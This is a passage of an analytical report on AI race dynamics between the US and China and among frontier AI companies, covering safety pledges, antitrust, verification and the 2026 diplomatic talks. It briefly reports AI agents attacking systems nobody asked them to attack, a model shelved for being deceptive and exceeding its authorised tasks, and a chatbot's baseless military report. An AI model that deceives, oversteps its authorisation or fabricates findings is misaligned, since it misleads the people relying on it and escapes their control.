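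The United States and China have conflicting political values, and understanding each other better could make that conflict worse. In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that a group of democracies build powerful AI first and keep key chips from their rivals. Backed by military superiority from AI, they would offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they became democratic. Amodei runs a company and doesn't speak for the American government, but a Chinese official would be right to see his proposal as a threat to one-party rule. Similarly, Americans who object to censorship in Chinese models, as the Trump administration does in its AI Action Plan, understand the Chinese government's policy correctly and dislike it.

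None of these conflicts requires either country to build superintelligence. Better chips, cheaper models and more accurate weapons would serve most of their aims. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers: losing the race, provoking a war, and losing control of AI. China would face the same dangers. If both governments believed this, and each thought the other did too, they could keep competing for markets and military advantage while agreeing not to race to superintelligence. But someone who thinks superintelligence will bring a decisive strategic advantage won't accept that the two kinds of competition can be separated, because superintelligence would then settle all the other conflicts at once.

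### Actions that don't fit a simple race

In the summer of 2025, the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. American leaders would hardly have allowed this if they believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the anger of national security experts in Washington, who thought the decision was inconsistent with a plan called "Winning the Race". Under the administration's terms, the government would take 15 percent of the revenue, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Amodei said the sales were mortgaging the country's future. Lisa Su, who runs the American chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls but wanted to sell others so that more of the world would build on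 American technology.

The administration later allowed sales of the much more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States hasn't consistently been racing either. Officials defended the sales as a way to make money and keep China dependent on American suppliers, so the sales weren't an attempt to reassure a frightened rival. They fit a government that wants commercial leadership and doesn't take the AGI race very seriously. They also weaken the Chinese claim that Washington is determined to contain China's AI at any cost.

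China's response was just as hard to fit into a race. Chinese officials summoned Nvidia in 2025 over suspicions that its chips had hidden functions, which the company denied, whereas a government desperate to reach AGI would have bought every chip it could get. According to an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), China was likely to keep the chips out of government and defence purchases and push harder for its own. Beijing seems willing to accept slower AI progress now to avoid depending on the United States later. That choice makes much more sense if it expects the competition to last for decades than if it expects the race to end within a few years.

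## Competition among AI companies

Elon Musk, who founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others in 2015, sued it in 2024. Emails made public in the dispute show what the founders privately believed about their main rival, Google, which had bought the British AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Each side published emails to support its own case, so the selection isn't neutral. OpenAI has accused Musk of quoting a co-founder's journal out of context.

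### OpenAI's fear of Google

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In the same email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", run through a nonprofit so that the technology would belong to the world. By November he was planning bylaws requiring the board's consent before releasing anything that might endanger humanity, according to emails that OpenAI published.

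Musk was more alarmed, telling colleagues in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that its victory would be very bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy, according to the collection *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In September 2017 his co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head. But they were then negotiating with Musk over a new for-profit company, and told him they didn't want a structure that would let him become a dictator either. The talks ended when they refused to give him full control.

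The founders feared control by Musk for much the same reason as control by Hassabis. They doubted that anyone could be trusted with sole control of AGI, however good his present aims. Their fear was closer to calibrated uncertainty about future intentions than to a misreading of one man.

Musk's own view of DeepMind went further, but later evidence gives it little support. DeepMind's founders reportedly made Google agree to an ethics board and a ban on military uses when they sold the company. Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT came out but had not released it widely. Hassabis publicly backed slower AI development in September 2026. Nothing public suggests that Hassabis wants to rule the world, though none of this proves what he would do with AGI.

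The founders' distrust of Google as an owner looks more reasonable. A promise that DeepMind's founders obtained from Google in 2014 did not bind the company permanently. Google DeepMind is among the companies that once banned military applications and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

OpenAI probably would have been founded even if its founders had thought better of Hassabis. Altman's argument assumed only that someone would build AGI and that Google should not be first. Musk also insisted that OpenAI raise "billions" of dollars to be relevant compared with Google, according to emails reported by Fortune (2024). OpenAI was founded partly to keep Google from winning, but its release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made Google compete harder, and Google hurried out its own chatbot within months.

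### Why Anthropic stays at the frontier

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their company in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why people who were afraid of AI would build it. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their models, so a careful company at the frontier could make the industry safer by publishing its methods, attracting the best people and pushing other companies to copy it. He calls this a "race to the top".

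Amodei says, for example, that when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite the practice whether or not it mattered to them, which could mislead the other companies about what recruits care about.

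Amodei admits that the strategy involves a tension, because the leading company has the most influence on others but also speeds up the field by being ahead. He adds that a company that isn't leading can still push others to raise their standards, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz uses this point to argue that Anthropic's race to the front makes others race to superintelligence as well as to higher standards, and that a company in second or joint first place could have much of the good influence with less of the harm.

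Altman in 2015 and Amodei in 2026 both assumed that others would build powerful AI anyway. This was a sensible prediction, and they did not need to think their rivals were malicious to make it. But each new company that acts on the assumption makes it more accurate for the rest, so security seekers race even though they trust each other's motives.

At least once, an AI company seems to have misread a rival's plans. Time reported that Anthropic had trained a first version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. According to The Atlantic, rumours of an Anthropic chatbot spread inside OpenAI that autumn, and OpenAI's leaders told staff to launch their own within weeks, which became ChatGPT. If both reports are right, OpenAI was hurrying to beat a company that had chosen to wait. Better information might have delayed the launch, though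 probably not for long, since OpenAI had a much stronger model almost ready to sell.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI decides which rivals are value-aligned, and it has never said that one qualifies.

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The commitment applied largely regardless of what rivals did.

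On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor reported that one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

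This argument depends only on what rivals will do, so it would hold even if every rival were a security seeker that was unwilling to go first. A greedy company that wanted to be free of the promise could make the same argument, so outsiders can't learn much about Anthropic's motives from it. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some decided such promises from any AI company were worthless. Even if Anthropic was right to change the policy, the change gave rivals a reason to expect less restraint.

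Other companies had already said that their safety policies could depend on what competitors did. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its own safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. By July 2026 Axios had published an article titled *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

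The heads of the companies have nevertheless said repeatedly they would prefer to go slower together. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. Amodei said he was confident that he and Hassabis could work out a slower pace between their companies if there were no Chinese competition. Musk sounded more resigned in June 2025, saying that AI would happen with or without him and that he would rather take part than watch.

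In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to help develop ways to slow automated AI development. They wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The rivals in Acharya and Ramsay's model lack such knowledge.

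The four chiefs went further on 12 September. Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), after a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. Within nine hours Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed his essay or its direction, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk's "Dario is right" was the biggest surprise, because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown by the industry. His AI company, now called SpaceXAI, was also one of three to receive failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's index that summer.

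Their agreement had limits. Anthropic committed to taking only one of the three steps in Amodei's plan on its own, which was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps need coordination within the industry and between governments, and Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Altman said that progress would remain rapid, only "slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown altogether, so a company that understood his position correctly would have less reason to hold back.

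The executives also risked very little by saying these things. American elections were 51 days away and members of Congress were looking for ways to crack down on AI, so the executives had good reason to sound responsible. David Sacks, by then a former White House official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their statements were a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules written to suit the companies they govern.

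### What the companies gave up

About two weeks later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, Reuters reported on 28 September. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up some sales and publicity, but it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Business customers also dislike software that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so a company that cared only about profit might have done the same.

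Anthropic's delay was longer. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft (StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads by three months, six weeks is nearly half of its lead. He also said that American models usually lead Chinese ones by at most 6 to 12 months, and six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of that.

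According to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. These moves are probably better evidence of its priorities than the delay, since those people can't build models at the same time. But Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, though investors may have been reacting to rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough that had circulated over the weekend. If they were rewarding caution, the delay cost Anthropic less than it seems, and a greedy company could have afforded it too.

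Both companies acted voluntarily, which is evidence against the most cynical view of the industry. But their actions are small compared with the danger they describe. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

### Money and talent

Even if the heads of all the companies read one another correctly, they would still want revenue. Selling AI brings a company gains beyond safety, so in the terms used for states, every commercial developer is partly greedy, however sincere its people are. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. The company had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to go public. Karpf concluded that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, nobody should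 leave the decision to him.

Anthropic's share sale on 19 November 2026 was worth about $81 billion, and the Associated Press called it the biggest initial public offering ever. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its mission against profit. It now also has public shareholders, who can sell if growth disappoints them. Altman cited stock market pressure as a reason to keep OpenAI private. He said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do that work better as a private company.

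Competition for researchers adds to the pressure. In December 2015, just before OpenAI's public launch, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join. Musk wrote a few months later that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or lose to DeepMind. Leading researchers want to work on the strongest models with plenty of computing power, so a company that slows down alone risks losing the people it would need to catch up, even if its rivals are benign.

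Jacob Coxon, who said he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he said that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. He is only one witness, and many of his former colleagues would disagree. But if he is right, either company is correct when it expects the other to race.

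### Sincere rivals who disagree about who should lead

Even two companies with no interest in money could race, if each thought itself the safer winner. Suppose that each cares only about avoiding a disaster. Each thinks the chance of disaster is 10 percent if it builds AGI first and 30 percent if the rival does. A company that races adds 5 points to its own risk. If both race or both hold back, each has an even chance of winning, and a company that races alone wins nine times out of ten. Both companies would then see the overall chance of disaster like this:

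| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 20% | 32.5% |
| **Company races** | 16.5% | 25% |

Each company thinks that racing makes disaster less likely whatever its rival does, so both race and accept a 25 percent risk when they could have had 20 percent. Each may already know that the other sincerely wants only to protect humanity, so telling them more about each other's intentions would change nothing.

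At least one of the companies must be wrong, since they can't both be the safer one. The error is about competence, so it falls outside the misperception component. If they came to agree that the risk was 20 percent whoever won, each would hold back, even if the other raced. With these numbers, racing is the better choice regardless of what the rival does only while each company believes itself safer by more than about 11 percentage points. Below that, a company's choice again depends on what it expects its rival to do. Outside evaluators who could compare the companies' safety practices might therefore do more good than private assurances.

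Actual disagreements are harder to settle because they also concern values. The OpenAI founders who feared Hassabis and then Musk were arguing about who should have power over AGI. Testing whether a model deceives people can't determine whether Amodei, Altman or Musk should decide how the world uses it.

Critics accuse Anthropic in particular of believing it would be a safer winner of the AI race than its rivals. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy organisation, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say that Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself beyond human control "yet races to build it first". They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors and employees while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. The statement rejects Anthropic's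 "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

Constantin (2026) noted in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories make an odd alliance. They include Nobel and Turing prize winners, Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to stop the race to superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, who helped start a movement for faster AI development. Their statement is good evidence that Anthropic has lost the trust of people with very different views on how fast AI should advance. It is weaker evidence about the company's motives, because a sincere company that believed in its own strategy would also have stayed at the frontier and raised money.

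In his essay of 30 November, Amodei addressed the substance of the charge, denying that a race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He conceded that Anthropic had made many mistakes, but argued that its record supports the strategy because it had several times given up revenue and parts of its lead. He still rejected a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The essay may persuade readers that he means well, but that can't satisfy those who object to any company, however well-meaning, building powerful AI first.

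### A government above the rivals

Unlike the United States and China, American AI companies have a government that can give orders to all of them. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) describes how the White House shut down access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. The Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. An order to one company leaves its rivals free to race, but a law that set the same limits for every company would remove their need to trust one another, at least within the United States.

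Amodei's proposals give a rough idea of how much difference such a law might make. He wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself, which is roughly a sixth to a quarter of what it would accept under a rule that also bound its rivals. The difference could count as misperception only if the rivals would secretly have been willing to match a longer wait.

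People at rival AI companies also know each other far better than officials of rival governments do. Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI, and Schulman went from OpenAI to Anthropic before joining Thinking Machines. Researchers at different companies have friends in common, attend the same conferences and sometimes live together. Those who change employers bring a good sense of what their former bosses want. Large errors about a rival's motives should therefore be less common among companies than among states, although OpenAI's founders still imagined the worst about Hassabis.

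On the other hand, companies face a legal obstacle that governments don't. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, since customers normally gain from competition. Nine days after the four chiefs spoke out, a lawsuit accused their companies of illegally coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Two governments can reassure each other in private talks, but if executives held such talks, plaintiffs could use them as evidence of an illegal agreement.

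AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep new competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the companies' sincerity, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Officials have difficulty judging the companies' intentions because an agreement to slow down for safety would look much like one to protect the leaders' profits, and a single agreement could easily serve both purposes.

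The companies may not need an antitrust exemption. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one, but many wanted officials to explain what the law allows. The Justice Department could do this in a business review letter, which tells companies whether the department would challenge a particular plan. One expert cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision as an obstacle. A society of engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous, and the court refused to accept safety as an excuse for suppressing competition.

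Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The law also allows a company to act alone, so OpenAI didn't need permission to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, nor did Anthropic to delay its next model. Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Antitrust law matters most when a cautious company would want an agreement with its rivals before accepting a delay of more than a few weeks.

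## Attempts to correct beliefs: signals, inspection and the 2026 US-China talks

A government that has frightened its rival unintentionally can say it meant no threat, but a greedy government would say the same. Suppose an American analyst thinks China is equally likely to be greedy or a security seeker. If 90 percent of greedy governments and 95 percent of security seekers would promise to develop AI responsibly, a promise from China should raise the analyst's estimate that it is a security seeker from 50 percent to only 51 percent. If 10 percent of greedy governments and 60 percent of security seekers would open their data centres to inspectors, China's doing so should raise the estimate to 86 percent.

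Talk can still help. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, talk prevents races because some tough governments gain by admitting that they are tough. Officials can also give a rival information it can check, such as how many chips a data centre holds.

### What makes an act informative

An act reveals a government's intentions only if, as in Kydd's model, it would hurt a greedy actor much more than a security seeker. Burning a billion dollars would show only that a government had the money, because both types would lose the same amount.

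Mikhail Gorbachev's speech to the United Nations in December 1988 is a good example of a credible signal. He announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with assault-landing and river-crossing units. These forces were much more useful for invading the West than for defending the East, so losing them would have mattered far more to a Soviet Union that planned to attack than to one that wanted only to defend itself. Western governments could also watch the tanks leave. Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing in 1985 had impressed Washington much less, because the Soviet Union had just finished a round of tests and could resume testing at any time.

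*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI and describes four ways a signal can be costly. A leader can make a promise that would be embarrassing to break, bear a cost immediately, commit to bearing costs over time, or bear a cost now that later benefits may offset. Most AI signals so far have been promises, and leaders have rarely suffered much for breaking them.

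| Act | Could a greedy government easily afford it? | What could the rival check? | What might it expose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising to keep humans in control | Yes | Very little | Nothing |
| Sharing safety research | Usually | Whether the methods work | Some details of advanced models |
| Reporting its own AI accidents | Minor ones, yes | Whether the accident happened | Weaknesses in its systems |
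| Letting inspectors into data centres | Only if it had others hidden | How many chips are there and what they are doing | Targets and trade secrets |
| Limiting its largest training runs | Not if the limit really held it back | Little without inspection | Depends on the inspection |

Sharing safety research can make both sides safer without revealing much about either's aims. In 1962 an American defence official, John McNaughton, publicly described new coded locks that prevented anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt them. This revealed little about American aims, because even a United States seeking domination would have wanted Soviet weapons not to go off by accident. A country seeking domination would likewise want its rival to have methods that stop AI agents from escaping their developers' control.

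Giving up a capability is a stronger signal, but only if the capability was worth having, which the biological weapons Nixon gave up were not. The same AI limit could also require more sacrifice from one side than the other. If China promised not to train models larger than its chips could support anyway, it would give up nothing, while the United States might lose its lead by making the same promise.

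### The price of inspection

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, though both would save money, because inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may help their own government attack. They found this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Those arms races account for almost 40 percent of all the world's arming over the past two centuries.

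Suppose a greedy government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 5 and a mutual race at 1. If it signs an agreement and cheats, inspectors catch it with probability *d*, and its rival then races too. Cheating is therefore worth 5 − 4*d* on average, which is more than the 4 it gets from restraint unless inspectors would catch it at least a quarter of the time. But the government will refuse to sign if inspections would expose secrets worth more than 3, the amount it gains by avoiding a mutual race. If inspectors would have to learn secrets worth 3.5 to catch cheating a quarter of the time, no agreement is possible, however well each side understands the other.

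AI makes the first requirement harder to meet if a secret lead would be very valuable. If racing alone were worth 20, inspectors would have to catch 84 percent of cheats before their leads became too large to reverse.

A government that refuses inspection may therefore be hiding only its weak points. Saddam Hussein destroyed most of Iraq's banned weapons in 1991 but kept obstructing inspectors. He had reason to worry about what they might see. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed the security forces that protected him as well as suspected weapons sites. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States went to war in 2003 partly because of that belief.

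Inspectors can sometimes check one fact without learning much else. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. They X-rayed part of each missile as it left, which was enough to tell a permitted type from a banned one. Researchers are trying to build similar tools for AI verification.

### Chips, data centres and model weights

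Chips are the easiest part of AI to count, because a few factories make almost all the advanced ones. Two governments could keep a register of them and have inspectors check samples of it. Each government could also use the register to find targets if it ever wanted to sabotage the other's AI.

A chip could instead report information about itself, such as its location. In late 2025, Nvidia built optional software that estimates which country a chip is in by measuring delays when it communicates with other computers. An American official might consider this a mild precaution, while a Chinese official might see it as a way for a foreign company to track or disable China's computers. Chinese regulators had already summoned Nvidia over suspected hidden functions. A shared design that engineers from both countries could take apart would be less alarming, though China's own chips would need it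 too.

Satellites can spot large data centres and estimate how much power they use, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out. The chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. The developer would later give an account of the whole training run to inspectors, who would repeat small parts of the run to check that the saved records matched. A developer who had lied would struggle to produce an account that fitted the records. But the inspectors would need to see training data and methods, which are among a company's most valuable secrets, unless they did the checking on sealed computers that both sides trusted.

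Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest combining six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower protections. A cheat would have to defeat several of these at once. If three checks were independent and each had a 40 percent chance of catching a violation, together they would catch 78 percent, so no single check would have to be intrusive enough to do that alone. Baker and colleagues warn that some of the technology doesn't exist yet and that nobody has tested the rest against a determined government.

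*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), is more optimistic and concludes that governments could verify a number of possible agreements without speculative advances in technology. The two assessments are compatible, because a rule about very large data centres is much easier to verify than one about what researchers may try on a few hundred chips.

Model weights are the hardest thing to inspect. A rival that copied them would have the model itself, so no government is likely to hand them over. Instead, the developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights and let inspectors test the model in a secure building and take away only the results. The access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators in September 2026 did not extend to foreign governments. Even perfect tests would cover only the models a country declared. To be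 confident there were no others, inspectors would still have to count chips.

### The talks from 2024 to September 2026

The American and Chinese governments have tried none of this with each other, but they have talked about AI. At their first meeting on it, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither could check that the other would comply. Greedy and frightened leaders alike would want to stop software from starting a nuclear war, so the statement revealed little about either side's wider aims. It did address the specific fear that the other side might automate its launch decisions.

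The Geneva meeting didn't become a regular dialogue. The two governments discussed AI again when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but accounts of the result differ. According to MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026), they agreed to establish shared guardrails. The Next Web reported that they hadn't said publicly what any guardrails would cover, and that officials were only considering regular talks on AI risk. No signed text emerged. The safest reading is that the leaders agreed only to keep discussing AI.

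US and Chinese officials discussed AI again in New York in September, during trade talks. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, wanted an emergency hotline and a shared view of the main dangers, such as AI agents that escape control, as Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported.

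On 24 September, the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The same day, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. Trump may have been bargaining, or repeating something Xi's officials had told him privately. Otherwise, he had misread China's position on a subject the two were about to discuss.

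At the summit, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

### One agreement in two vocabularies

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate accounts published by the two governments. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". In both accounts, the purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. The timing differs slightly, with the White House putting the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026".

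The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's published text doesn't reflect any such agreement. When Bessent spoke about the "SI" dialogue in November, China's state news agency reported it as a dialogue on artificial intelligence (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*).

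Diplomats often let each side keep its own wording so that both can sign. That could cause trouble here, because the channel depends on both sides agreeing on what counts as an incident. An "SI incident" could be anything from a chatbot leaking a customer's address to a catastrophe.

Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an outlet linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that the November talks should start by defining a major risk and a serious loss of control. The two sides would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen to a side that failed to report. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reported that Beijing doesn't want Washington to decide by itself what counts as a serious threat, a dispute that underlies the definitions.

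### The Shenzhen meeting

Bessent described the American plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's ambassador, Xie Feng, told the same audience that both countries would gain from cooperation and lose from confrontation (Sedensky, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*, 2026).

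Meanwhile, around the beginning of November, the American government ordered its civilian agencies to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from their computers, as Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) noted. On 16 November the government further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips. The next day, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

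Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it. Xi repeated that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

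It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation may have served as the exchange, or officials may have met privately. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published by Caixin on 24 November, still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. Neither government seems to have published an account of a separate session, a definition of an incident or a procedure for the channel. The only reported result is Trump's undefined "minimum guardrails".

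### What the talks could and couldn't correct

Bessent said in his speech that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but also that "our interests will not always coincide". The first remark is consistent with the spiral model, while the second describes a conflict of aims that better understanding would not remove.

A near miss earlier in 2026 was the kind of misunderstanding he may have had in mind. According to Huxiu's summary of a CNN report, an American military analyst used a chatbot during the conflict with Iran to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces prepared to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before the New York talks.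 Huxiu infers that the incident led to the channel, but neither government has connected the two, and Bessent may already have wanted a channel.

The channel probably wouldn't have prevented this mistake. American officers planning a surprise boarding would hardly have called Beijing to ask about the cargo, and a denial would have meant little. The channel could have helped a few hours later, if the boarding had gone ahead and Chinese commanders were trying to work out whether the United States had begun a blockade. That may matter because, in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, rivals who know how their moves have been misread can recover from a misreading that would otherwise last.

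Suppose Chinese AI agents attack an American power company, and American officials think there is a 30 percent chance that the Chinese government ordered it. They expect China to send an alert after 80 percent of accidents, but also to fake one after 40 percent of deliberate attacks. If an alert arrives, they should lower the chance that the attack was deliberate to 18 percent. If none arrives, they should raise it to 56 percent. A working channel therefore makes silence more alarming. It would be dangerous to open one without agreeing on what has to be reported, since a government might stay silent because it considered the incident too minor.

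A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two countries had a line for such calls.

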